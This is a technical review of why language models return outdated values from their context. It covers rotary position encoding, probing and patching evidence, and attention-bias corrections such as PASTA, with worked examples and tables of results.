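$$s(t) = \sum_b w_b \cos(t\,\theta_b + \psi_b)$$

with one term for each rotating pair $b$. The pair turns by the angle $\theta_b$ per token. Its query and key parts start out at an angle $\psi_b$ to each other, and its amplitude $w_b$ is the product of their lengths divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

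If the current statement is $t_c$ tokens away and the old one is $t_o$ tokens away, the difference in score consists of terms of the form $\cos A - \cos B$. A standard identity turns each of them into a product:

$$\cos A - \cos B = 2 \sin\frac{A+B}{2}\, \sin\frac{B-A}{2}$$

Write $m = (t_c + t_o)/2$ for the midpoint between the statements and $\delta = t_o - t_c$ for the number of tokens that separate them. The difference becomes

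$$s(t_c) - s(t_o) = 2 \sum_b w_b\, \sin\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_b\,\delta\right)\, \sin(\psi_b + \theta_b\, m)$$

The softmax turns this difference into a ratio of weights, $e^{\,s(t_c) - s(t_o)}$, as long as the scores go into it unscaled.

The first sine depends only on how far apart the statements are. The second depends on how far back the two of them lie, and it changes sign as they recede. Take a single pair with a frequency of 0.1, an amplitude of 1 and a phase $\psi$ of 0, and two statements that are always ten tokens apart:

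| Distance of current value | Distance of old value | Score of current value | Score of old value | Difference | Current value's share of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.54 | −0.42 | +0.96 | 72% |
| 25 | 35 | −0.80 | −0.94 | +0.14 | 53% |
| 40 | 50 | −0.65 | 0.28 | −0.94 | 28% |
| 73 | 83 | 0.53 | −0.43 | +0.96 | 72% |

When the two statements are 10 and 20 tokens back, the more recent value gets 72 percent of the weight. After thirty more tokens of unrelated text, the old value is favored by nearly as much, although the order and spacing of the statements haven't changed. After about 63 tokens, the pair of dimensions has made a full turn, and the preference returns to its starting point.

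A pair that rotates more slowly keeps the same preference over a longer distance, but it produces a smaller difference in score between the two statements. To keep the same preference over 30,000 tokens, a pair must rotate less than half a turn in that distance, or at most about 0.0001 radians per token. For statements 100 tokens apart, the difference in score is then at most 0.01 times the amplitude, so the pair would need an amplitude of about 100 to score the current value one point higher than the old one.

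Real heads combine many pairs of different speeds. Guo and colleagues prove that for any such combination, the difference between the two statements' scores averages zero over all possible distances, with the gap between them held fixed. Rotary encoding therefore can't guarantee that the newer statement scores higher by a fixed amount at every distance. Some heads may still score newer statements higher throughout the lengths that occur in practice, because a slow wave can keep falling over a whole context window.

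Under the softmax, adding unrelated tokens with fixed scores reduces the weight on both statements in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. In this account, unrelated lines after the update can favour the old value only by increasing the distances. That would fit the overwrite test, where unrelated lines lowered Qwen's accuracy if the prompt also contained old values, but such lines can interfere in other ways in a full model.

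### Rotary encoding over long distances

The wave in the example has one frequency. In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) study rotary position embedding (RoPE) with many frequencies and prove that attention scores lose two useful properties as the context grows. A head becomes no more likely to favour a nearby position than one much farther away, and a key that outscores another at one position may score lower at a different position. The probability of each failure approaches 0.5.

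Losing the preference for nearby positions is directly relevant to updates because the current value is the nearer of two similar statements. The other failure involves keys with different content, such as those for a statement about meals and one about music.

Developers of long-context models commonly increase the base, a number that sets how quickly the pairs turn. A larger base makes them turn more slowly. According to Du and colleagues, this makes a head better at distinguishing tokens but worse at distinguishing positions, and no base preserves both abilities. This would matter when a value is updated, since a head with slow pairs could reliably find every statement about meals but have trouble telling which came last.

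The severity of this problem depends on how a trained head uses its pairs. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, drops earlier assumptions about how strength is distributed across frequencies. It gives the rotation speeds for a head with 64 pairs and the base that Llama 3 uses. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one. A head that relies mainly on the slow pairs will have stable preferences over the whole text.

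The calculation treats the contribution of the fast pairs as random noise with mean zero and variance $U_H^2/2$, where $U_H$ is the combined strength of the fast pairs. A preference between two keys reverses wherever the noise outweighs the steady lead from the slow pairs.

Suppose the slow pairs give the right key a lead of 2 points. With $U_H = 2$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the preference reverses at about 8 percent of distances. With $U_H = 6$, it reverses at about 32 percent. As the text grows, more pairs complete enough turns to count as fast, so the lead shrinks and the noise grows. If the lead disappeared, the preference would reverse at 50 percent of distances.

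Weakening the fast pairs wouldn't solve the problem, because the head also uses them to tell neighbouring positions apart. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, beyond some length a given preference between two keys can't be both stable and sensitive to a one-token shift.

They also developed a diagnostic tool and applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B Instruct on 49 task settings. The tool records queries and keys from an ordinary run and recalculates their scores at other distances. Reasoning tasks were more vulnerable to reversed preferences than the other settings, and tasks that required finding one key among many were more vulnerable to poor resolution of positions. These ratings describe how individual scores would change if only the distance changed. In a real text of a different length, earlier layers would also produce different queries and keys.

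Old-value errors can occur in short contexts. Qwen made them in prompts of 20 lines, whereas Du and colleagues analyse the limit of very long texts. For such short prompts, the formula for two statements is more relevant than the coin-toss result.

### What trained models add

Guo and colleagues' one-layer model assumes that all statements of a variable have the same content key and differ only in position and value. It also assumes that the head copies each value faithfully, that no later step changes it, and that the chance of an answer equals its attention weight. Under these simplifying assumptions, the model loses no information but still returns old values. It does not establish how often such errors arise this way in practice.

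The assumption that content keys are equal is probably the least realistic. In a trained model, the key at "Mediterranean" can include information from the words "I'd like to switch to", and earlier layers can mark a statement as the second or third of its kind. The binding experiments found such positional signals in lists of pairs.

Qwen clearly has some information about order. In the shortest overwrite prompts, it gave the latest value 91 percent of the time when there were three values and 51 percent when there were nine. A head that ignored order would pick the latest value a third of the time with three values and 11 percent with nine. An explanation of Qwen's errors therefore has to account for why its use of order becomes less reliable as old values accumulate.

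Guo and colleagues derived two linear scores from the models' internal states, one for whether a value belongs to the right variable and one for how recent it is. The variable score alone predicted 79.2 percent of Qwen's answers and 67.4 percent of Llama's. Adding the recency score reduced these figures to 43.0 and 39.6 percent. If these models represent recency, they don't simply add it to the variable match in the way this test assumed.

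The measurements in Pythia-160M do not isolate the effect of rotary encoding either. Head 10's near-tie between current and old values is the kind of case the theory describes, but the head's scores depend on both content and position. Recalculating the scores at other distances while keeping the recorded queries and keys fixed, as Wu, Du and Peng's tool does, would show how much of the old value's lead comes from distance. If the old value still led at every distance, the cause would be what earlier layers had written into the keys.

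## When the right value arrives and still loses

When Pythia-160M answered with an old value, its most influential head still gave the current value an average attention weight of 0.40. So some information about the current value can reach the answer position even when the model gets the answer wrong.

Suppose that a head has read both times in the train example and left this state at the last "at":

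$$h = 0.4\,r_{\text{nine}} + 0.6\,r_{\text{six}}$$

Each time of day has its own direction $r$ of length 1, at right angles to the others, and its logit is the strength of that direction. "Six" has a logit of 0.6, "nine" has 0.4, and all other times have 0, so the model outputs "six".

If a researcher trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each time, the probes for "nine" and "six" would both return "yes" in this state. The model still answers "six" because the head passed on more of "six" than of "nine", not because a later layer interfered.

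### What a probe at the answer position shows

A successful probe for "nine" shows that some attention head carried information about it, perhaps through several positions, because only attention moves information between positions.

It doesn't show that the model has any record of "nine" being the right time. Even a probe that predicts the right value, like the one Guo and colleagues trained for current values, may rely on some other cue.

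In the train example, times from the first sentence might arrive along slightly different directions than times from the second. If every question in the training texts is about the person in the first sentence, the probe can be right every time without using the question. Researchers can rule this out by asking about Dana in half of the texts and about Omar in the other half, keeping everything else the same.

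*Lost with a Map* (2026) tested both kinds of probe on dialogues in which a detail changes. Probes recovered the old value at its mention 87 to 90 percent of the time and the new value at its mention 89 to 94 percent. At the position where the model had to act, a probe for identifying the current value had near-chance accuracy. Yet the models' behaviour improved with size, so the larger ones were apparently using information that the probe missed.

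A probe's failure to find information in a state is weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a state can contain information that a linear probe cannot extract. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) notes that the state at a name can serve as an address for a lookup even if no probe can find the value there.

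Patching shows that probes can mislead in both directions. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found final-layer positions where probes could decode the count but patching no longer changed the answer. It also found middle-layer positions where patching changed the answer although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a probe that separates true from false statements. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction were not reliably the ones that changed the model's behaviour.

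### Two margins for one answer

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues studied errors in which the right value may have reached the answer position in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, a February 2026 preprint. Their prompts assign "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, continue with long filler, and then ask for KEY1. There are about 50 candidate answers, each a single token. In the filler used for most tests, the competitor, "banana", appears another 12 times.

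A model can fail here by naming the wrong candidate or by giving something that isn't a candidate at all, such as punctuation. The team measures the two separately. If $C$ is the set of candidates and $z_x$ is the logit of token $x$, then

$$\text{GateGap} = \max_{v \in C} z_v - \max_{x \notin C} z_x$$

$$\text{ValueGap} = z_{\text{right}} - \max_{v \in C,\; v \ne \text{right}} z_v$$

The gate margin is positive if the best candidate beats every other token in the vocabulary. The value margin is positive if the right candidate beats the other candidates. The model gives the right answer when both are positive.

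Suppose "apple" has a logit of 5.0, "banana" 6.8 and the strongest non-candidate, a line break, 6.2. The gate margin is 6.8 − 6.2 = 0.6, so the model outputs a candidate. The value margin is 5.0 − 6.8 = −1.8, so the candidate it outputs is "banana". The logits are invented, but the margins are close to the averages for Qwen2.5-3B at 256 filler tokens, which were 0.56 and −1.81.

A variant with only one key produced the opposite failure. The filler again repeated a competitor, but no key had that word as its value. At 256 filler tokens, the right value led all other candidates in 91 percent of prompts, yet Qwen2.5-3B gave it as the answer in only 24 percent. In nearly all the errors, the model output something that wasn't a candidate. With two keys, the right value led the candidates in only 16 percent of prompts. So repetition alone did not make the competitor win at this length. It also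 mattered that the competitor was the value of a similar key, though adding the second assignment also changed the prompt's layout.

Both margins describe the output, so neither shows where the error began. The value margin would be negative whether the heads had read only "banana" or had read "apple" correctly and a later layer had overridden it.

### How often the right value was decodable

The team trained linear probes on the residual stream at the answer position and tested them on errors in which Qwen2.5-3B named a wrong candidate. In a second task, one key received three values in turn and the question asked for the first, so a wrong answer was usually one of the later values.

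| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe, middle layer | Probe, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| First of three values | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| First of three values | 512 | 0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Chance is about 2 percent, so the right value was often decodable at the end of the computation. The low figures for the middle layer suggest that most of the information arrives in the second half of the network. They don't prove it, because each probe had only about 400 training prompts, or about eight for each of the 50 possible values.

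In the hardest setting, the final probe missed the right value in seven of eight errors. If the model always had the answer but failed to output it, the probe should have done about as well at 512 tokens as at 256. It did worse, which fits a simpler explanation, that less of the right value reaches the answer position at 512 tokens.

The question in the two-key task is always about KEY1, and the correct answer in the other task is always the first value. A probe could therefore succeed by learning to recover the first value. The 74 percent is good evidence that "apple" reached the answer position, but it doesn't show that anything there marked "apple" as the answer.

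The paper's accuracy figures also disagree. For Qwen2.5-3B with two keys and 256 filler tokens, one table gives 10.7 percent and another gives 20.0 percent. Each figure comes from 800 prompts with the same format and kind of filler, and the difference is about five standard errors, too large to be chance. A smaller run gave 20.3 percent. Karim and colleagues mention that the candidate words can differ slightly between experiments, which may be the reason. The model named a wrong candidate in nearly the same share of its errors in both tables, 65 and 64 percent.

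### Is it a routing failure?

Karim and colleagues call these errors routing failures that happen when the answer is read out, after the model has encoded the right value. They define routing efficiency as the share of the available information about the right value $V$ that the model's choice of candidate $Y$ preserves:

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

Here $H$ is the final state at the answer position and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Using a formula based on accuracy, they estimate that the model's choice contains at least 0.45 nats of information, compared with about 2.32 for the probe on errors. (A nat is a unit of information, and identifying one of 50 values takes 3.91.)

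A lower limit on the information in the model's choice can't show that the choice contains little information. A model that always named the word after the right one on the candidate list would have zero accuracy, but its answers would completely reveal the right value. The paper also treats the 2.32 as a rough guide, not a strict bound. The comparison makes the size of the gap easier to picture but adds little information beyond the probe's accuracy.

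The patching results give more evidence about the cause. For each failing prompt, the team built a matching prompt on which the model succeeded, with the same keys and values at the same positions but random filler in place of the repeated competitor. They then copied the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time from the successful run into the failing run. The table lists the attention layer that recovered most of the logit difference between the right value and its competitor, and the feed-forward layer with the lowest result.

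| Model | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +18% (layer 33) | −20% (layer 35) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +23% (layer 21) | −10% (layer 25) |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | +36% (layer 25) | −19% (layer 25) |

Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention restores the right value and late feed-forward layers corrupt it. Because they patched from the successful run into the failing one, their result supports only part of this. Attention output from the successful run helped, so attention in the failing run must have delivered too little of "apple" relative to "banana", as one would expect if the repeated competitor had drawn the heads away from "apple".

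The negative numbers are evidence against the paper's conclusion about feed-forward layers. If these layers had caused the error in the failing run, replacing their output with that from a successful run should have helped. Instead, the replacement was worse for "apple" than the failing run's own output.

This could happen if a late layer weakens whichever candidate is ahead. Suppose it takes one point from the leader. In the failing run, "apple" has 4 points and "banana" has 7, and the layer reduces "banana" to 6. In the successful run, the same layer takes the point from "apple". Copying that output into the failing run leaves "apple" with 3 points and "banana" with 7, so the gap grows from 2 points to 4. The layer lowers the right value's score in successful runs, but it doesn't cause the failure.

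The behavior of one head in Gemma also fits a problem with attention. Removing head 2 in layer 25 from failing runs raised the right value's logit relative to its competitor's by 0.51, so the head had been promoting the competitor. Replacing its output with that from the successful run recovered 17 percent of the difference.

"Routing failure" is a fair name if it means that too little of the right value gets from its place in the text to the answer position, but it misleads if it suggests that the model completes the lookup and then fails to output the result. The toy state with 0.4 of "nine" and 0.6 of "six" would produce the same probe result without any fault after reading. The team copied whole attention outputs, which combine the weights with the values, so the experiment can't distinguish heads that read the wrong tokens from heads that passed on the wrong content.

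### An odd word and a late feed-forward layer

Counting is a clearer case of a later layer changing an answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small Llama and Qwen models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten words. When one word was "banana", the right count was nine, but Qwen2.5-3B answered ten. In 10 of its 36 layers, the answer position attended to "banana" two to four times as much as to the average "apple".

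Venkatesh interprets this to mean that the model detects the odd word but does not use that information to correct its count. The attention weights alone can't establish this, because an unusual token may draw attention for many reasons, and a head would have to pass on something that lowers the count by one to correct it. The pattern also varied across the network. At layer 28, "banana" received only about a third as much attention as an average "apple", although one head gave it nearly six times as much.

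In the other experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered eight for a list of ten apples, while probes predicted the correct count almost perfectly from the first layer on. But the probes had only 13 training lists, with 3 to 15 apples, and each additional apple made the prompt longer, so a probe could have measured prompt length instead of a count.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tests this more strictly on seven models. When the models answered wrongly, a probe gave the right count 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent after shuffling the labels. The paper also warns against counting cases where the probe is right and the model is wrong. If a probe is right 95 percent of the time and a model is wrong half the time, 47.5 percent of cases would fit that description even if their errors were independent. The probe failed on counts beyond its training range, so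 it had not found a general representation of number.

Venkatesh traced the wrong answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, a feed-forward block near the end changed the top-ranked number from 12 to 8. Removing the block left the wrong answer for ten apples unchanged, so the block was not the only thing preventing the right count.

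The evidence is better in Llama-3.2-3B. With ten apples in the list, the leading number was 10 before the feed-forward block in layer 26 and 14 after it. Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average output over lists of ten different words. The model then answered 11, which is closer but still wrong. For lists of nine and eleven apples, the same replacement produced the right count.

Here a later layer clearly contributed to the error, since replacing the original block moved the output towards the right count. But each internal analysis used a single prompt per condition, and removing a block rarely restored the right count exactly.

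### A right value that no head had to fetch

In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) studied models with about 6,000 to 10,000 parameters. Each input gives the colour and shape of a left and a right object, and the model answers questions such as "shape of left". Training never included the question "shape of right". There are only 256 possible descriptions, so Ootani could test them all.

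On the untrained question, one version of the model named the left object's shape 87 percent of the time when the two shapes differed. A probe recovered the right object's shape from the final state 95 percent of the time, with chance at 25 percent. Changing the right object's shape in the input hardly affected the answer, while changing the left object's shape usually changed the answer to match.

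No attention head had to move the right value to the answer position here, although this looks like a case where the value arrives and loses. Ootani added the description as a vector to every token position, including the answer position, so the probe may only have found information that was there from the start. This is an exception to the rule that decodable information at the answer position must have come through attention.

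When Ootani gave the model the same description as text, an attention head did have to fetch the shape. The probe's accuracy then fell to 28 percent, close to chance, so the correct value was mostly missing at the answer position in the version that resembles reading from a context. The training set also gave the model no reason to learn "shape of right", so its preference for the left object may just be the habit it learned for shape questions.

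Ootani has withdrawn several claims from the first version of the paper, including an explanation of why some input formats were easier to learn from. The revised version keeps the result about reading the wrong object.

### Answers from training

The right value can also lose when it isn't in the context. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tests a model on questions such as who wrote a particular book. No token in the prompt supplies the author's name, so the model has to produce it from what it learned in training.

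They called an answer readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight wrong answers of the same kind. They measured this with the logit lens, a corrected version of it, and a trained probe. By each method, the right answer was readable in roughly a quarter to two fifths of the failures in their eight main models, compared with 10 to 15 percent for a probe trained on random labels. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of failures, so estimates of how often a model "has" the answer depend heavily on the method.

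The researchers then raised the strength of the right answer in the final state to the median for successful answers. This made the right answer's first token the top choice in 83 to 92 percent of failures, while a random change of the same size almost never did. The edit worked no better when the answer had been readable beforehand. In pairs matched for how far behind the right answer was, the edit worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often for readable answers.

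Pushing a final state towards a known answer can therefore succeed even when earlier layers contained no readable evidence for it. Getting the first token right did not guarantee a correct full answer, which appeared in only 30 to 38 percent of the edited failures.

To find where useful information came from, Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format but not another. Copying the outputs of late feed-forward layers from the successful format to the failed one recovered the first token of the answer in 50 to 90 percent of cases, so these layers can supply the right answer as well as work against it. Copying late attention outputs recovered it in 24 to 64 percent of cases, but the advantage over copying outputs from an unrelated question was statistically significant in only two of eight models.

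### Knowing where without giving the answer

Before these studies, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used the phrase "know but don't tell" in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* for the idea that models contain more information than their answers reveal. They gave models a list of 100 key-value pairs made of random identifiers and asked for one key's value. They then used a probe on the last token to try to identify the correct pair's position in the list.

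The probe could almost always do so in at least one layer, even when the model gave a wrong value. A similar gap appeared when the model had to find an answer in one of 30 documents. The model's answers tended to be less accurate when the right document was easiest to identify in a later layer.

The probe decoded the value's position, not the value itself. After locating pair 47, a model still has to read the value there, as in the lookbacks that first find a position and then fetch a word. These errors could therefore still be reading failures. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a document's location is different from being able to quote from it. The identifiers were also long, so a model could begin one correctly and make a mistake several tokens later.

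### Telling a reading failure from a later one

To locate an error, a researcher needs a failing prompt and a successful partner with matching token positions, such as the train example and its version with Omar's bus. The researcher can then proceed as follows:

1. **Check the output.** Make sure that the saved final state reproduces the model's own logits, and compute the gate and value margins. An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's study normalised this state twice, which distorted its results. If the gate margin is negative, the model has not chosen "six" over "nine" but has given something else.
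2. **Measure what the heads deliver.** For each head at the answer position, multiply the weights on "nine" and "six" by how strongly their values push towards each answer. If the total favours "six", the heads have delivered more of the wrong value.
3. **Follow the lead through the layers.** Use the logit lens to compare "nine" with "six" after each attention and feed-forward layer. If "nine" leads until a particular feed-forward layer, that layer is a suspect. The logit lens can be misleading in the middle of the network, so this step only suggests where to intervene.
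4. **Copy the attention weights.** Take them from the successful run and leave the values alone. If "nine" wins, better reading can repair the answer. If only copying the heads' complete outputs helps, the problem is probably in what the heads passed on.
5. **Copy the suspected feed-forward output.** Restore the original attention weights first. If "nine" now wins, the layer contributed to the error. Putting its failing output into the successful run should then weaken or reverse the right answer.
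6. **Run controls.** Repeat the patches with random components from the same layers and with states from an unrelated prompt.

A repair in step 4 doesn't prove that the original reading was wrong. Suppose the heads deliver 0.55 of "nine" and 0.45 of "six", and a feed-forward layer then adds 0.2 to "six". "Six" wins by 0.65 to 0.55, although the heads delivered more of the right value. If the successful run's weights deliver 0.8 of "nine" and 0.2 of "six", copying them makes "nine" win by 0.8 to 0.4, but it does so by compensating for a fault in the later layer. The researcher therefore has to check what the heads delivered in the original run before interpreting the patch.

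If the heads did favour "six", the cause may still lie in earlier layers that supplied their queries and keys, as it did in Pythia-160M.

Some answers are wrong because the model never computes the value it has to report, rather than because it reads the context poorly or a competing value wins. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) includes problems in which a model has to add two numbers without writing out its reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly, both numbers were decodable in 55 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent when it answered correctly. But the sum was largely missing from the residual stream when the answer was wrong. Changing the model's attention to the two numbers may not fix such an error.

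## Correcting the choice when the model answers

If a model gives an old value because its attention heads put too much weight on the old statement, shifting their attention to the current statement should correct the answer. This tests the explanation, although a strong enough shift can also compensate for a fault in a later layer. Guo and colleagues tried shifting attention this way on CICM's conversations about music, meals and learning styles.

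### Adding a bias to the scores

Just before the softmax, they add a bias $b$ to a head's attention scores at the tokens of the current value and subtract $b$ from its scores at the tokens of the old values. All other scores stay the same. Because the softmax uses exponentials, this multiplies the current value's weight by $e^{b}$ and the old values' weights by $e^{-b}$. The head then divides everything by a new total, which cancels when we compare the two:

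$$\frac{A'_{\text{current}}}{A'_{\text{old}}} = e^{2b}\,\frac{A_{\text{current}}}{A_{\text{old}}}$$

In the head that gave "Mediterranean" (current) a weight of 0.02, "gluten-free" (old) 0.06 and everything else 0.92, setting $b = 1$ changes the first two weights to about 0.055 and 0.022. "Mediterranean" had a third of the weight of "gluten-free" and now has about 2.5 times as much, so the ratio between them has grown by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. "Mediterranean" still gets only 5 percent of the head's total weight. With $b = 8$, the largest bias the team allowed, it would get 98 percent.

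In five models, the bias adapts to the input. If $\delta$ is the logarithm of the current-to-old ratio that a head already has, and $m$ is the target for that logarithm, the bias is

$$b = \min\!\left(8,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{m - \delta}{2}\right)\right)$$

A head that already favours the current value enough stays as it is. In the meal example, $\delta$ is ln(0.02/0.06), or −1.1. With a target of 4, which the team used in four of the five models, the bias is 2.55. This bias puts 22 percent of the head's weight on "Mediterranean" and 0.4 percent on "gluten-free", raising the ratio to about 55 to 1.

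The team used 240 of the 1,200 conversations to choose the heads. They calculated how much a slight bias in each head would raise the current value's score relative to the strongest old value's, ranked the heads by that increase, and tried sets of up to 32. The bias acts only at the last position of the prompt, so later turns can't undo it the way they undid the repaired keys in Pythia-160M.

### Results and controls

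For the reminder, the team inserted a message with the current value just before the question and did not change the models' attention. The models had the following accuracies on the other 960 conversations.

| Model | Type of bias | Unchanged | With bias | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | adaptive | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | adaptive | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | adaptive | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
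| Mistral-7B | adaptive | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | adaptive | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | fixed | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

The adaptive bias corrected about nine in ten old-value errors and spoiled only 3 of 1,328 correct answers.

For the two larger Qwen models, the team used a simpler version with eight heads and the same bias in every conversation. It corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-14B. The bias of 2 was probably not too weak, since it multiplies the current-to-old ratio by 55, and the team had also tried 4 and 8 when choosing it. The team may have picked the wrong heads, because it chose those whose attention differed most between errors and correct answers, and a head can show such a difference without affecting the answer. Because the method differed between models, the result doesn't show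 that larger models are harder to correct.

Three controls support the claim that the bias works by shifting attention between the two values:

- **Random positions.** Applying the bias to the same number of other tokens changed accuracy by less than half a point on average in every model.
- **Random heads.** Applying it to other heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 10 points on average. Making just any head read the right value is therefore not enough, perhaps because many heads don't pass on the word they read. This control is somewhat loose, since the adaptive rule can give the random heads larger or smaller biases.
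- **Reversed bias.** Favouring the old values lowered accuracy by 27 to 28 points in the Llama models and Gemma. It cost Mistral less than 4 points, but Mistral had only 5 percent to lose.

Some earlier attempts failed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, the bias did no better than it did in random heads.

### What the correction shows

Applying the bias requires knowing which value is current. A program finds it by searching the conversation for known variables, values and update phrases. Guo and colleagues point out that this program could answer the question by itself. So although the experiment shows that attention at the answer position can control which value the model gives, it does not offer a general remedy for old-value errors. The test conversations also used the same variables, values and templates as the conversations used to choose the heads.

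The users' late remarks about still considering an old value could be read as updates, but the parser doesn't count them, so some of the answers that the bias changed were probably defensible.

Correcting an error doesn't show what caused it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the bias corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors, even though the model's attention to old values, averaged over all heads, was about the same in errors as in correct answers. A few heads may have caused these errors, or the bias may have compensated for a fault elsewhere in the model. Guo and colleagues claim that they can control the choice, but not that the errors have a common cause.

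The reminder did better than the bias in the Qwen models and Mistral and worse in the Llama models and Gemma, although the team did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 40.5 to 98.5 percent with the reminder, so it can report the right value when the text repeats it just before the question. Llama-3.1-8B still failed in a third of the conversations. The remaining errors might occur because a reminder repeats the current value but leaves the old statements in place, where they can still compete for attention, but nobody has measured attention in these runs.

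### Marking text for the model to read

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method, PASTA, in which the user marks part of the prompt. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. This has the same effect as adding ln 100, or about 4.6, to the scores of the marked tokens. If the user marked "Mediterranean" in the example above, its weight would rise from 2 to 67 percent.

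The researchers chose the heads by steering each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and keeping the heads that helped on every task. Steering all the heads at once worked less well.

In one of their tests, which resembles an update, the prompt says that Kevin Garnett was previously a basketball player but is currently a baseball player, then asks about his profession. LLaMA-7B gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 58.5 percent of such cases. With PASTA, the figure was 98.8 percent when the researchers had chosen the heads using other tasks, and 99.6 percent when they had included this one. Putting asterisks or quotation marks around the new fact didn't help. Showing the model three solved examples raised the figure to 87.5 percent. When the researchers rephrased the question, the figure was 49.8 percent with the solved examples and 99.0 percent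 with PASTA.

These figures measure only which of two answers is more probable, and the model might still output something else. The old fact is also often true in the real world, so the model may favour it because of its training as well as the prompt.

Strong steering can also take attention away from other text that the model needs. In another task, the model read a short biography and had to give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, and the researchers marked the instruction. Steering heads chosen on other tasks raised LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON from 60 to 88 percent but lowered its rate of correct occupations from 55 to 49 percent. One likely reason is that the steered heads had less weight left for the biography. With heads chosen on all the tasks, both figures improved.

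Later methods still use this kind of bias. *COMPASS* (2025) adds the bias to the scores of context tokens, in selected heads and only at the last position. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) adds it to the scores of image tokens that show a chosen road user, and limits the size of the bias.

### Repeating the right value

Karim and colleagues changed the text instead of the attention. They restated the correct pair every 128 tokens in the filler to test whether their models failed because the right value was too far from the question.

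| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Without restating | With restating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 1,024 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | First of three values | 1,024 | 0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Two keys | 2,048 | 0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First of three values | 1,024 | 0.3% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First of three values | 2,048 | 0% | 0.3% |

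On the two-key task, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model can evidently give the right word in this format, even after a long text. But restating makes the right value more frequent as well as closer, and greater frequency alone could help. If $c$ copies of the right value all match the query equally well, and $k$ competitors score $D$ lower, the right value's share of the attention among them is

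$$\frac{c}{c + k\,e^{-D}}$$

With 13 competitors and a gap of 1, a single copy gets 17 percent of the attention. Eight more copies, about as many as the researchers added to 1,024 tokens of filler, raise the share to 65 percent without any change in distance. Comparing a single restatement near the question with one much farther away could separate the effect of distance from that of repetition.

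Another experiment in the paper suggests that distance isn't the whole explanation. In a more natural task, the models answered questions about notes by choosing from options in random order. With no filler, restating raised Gemma-2-9b-it's accuracy from 33 to 100 percent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only from 43.5 to 51 percent without filler, and from 43 to 60 percent with 2,048 filler tokens.

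Restating failed for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the question asked for the first of three values after 2,048 filler tokens. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer producing any of the candidate words. That can't be the whole reason, because the right value still trailed the strongest other candidate by 1.35 logits on average, down from 4.02 without restating. Even if the model had named a candidate, it would usually have named the wrong one.

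The researchers also designed two controls but did not report their results. One, the sham control, inserts an irrelevant statement in the same format. Without its results, we don't know how much of the improvement comes from repeating the format, which might prompt the model to give a candidate instead of punctuation. Format alone is unlikely to explain Qwen's result on the two-key task, where the right value went from 9.93 logits behind the strongest other candidate to 2.88 ahead.

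The wrong-value control restates the competitor instead of the correct value. If the model then gave the competitor just as reliably, it would be following whatever the inserted statements contain. If it still found the original pair in some cases, it would be doing more than copying the latest statement. Until someone reports this control, the 399 correct answers don't show that restating helps the model find the original assignment.

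### Training that strengthens retrieval heads

A bias or a reminder has to target the right value in every prompt. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, instead tried to improve retrieval permanently with a training method called RetMask. They first identified retrieval heads using the copying score from needle tests. For each of many ordinary user requests, they generated one answer with the normal model and one with its retrieval heads switched off. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to make the normal model's answers more probable relative to the others.

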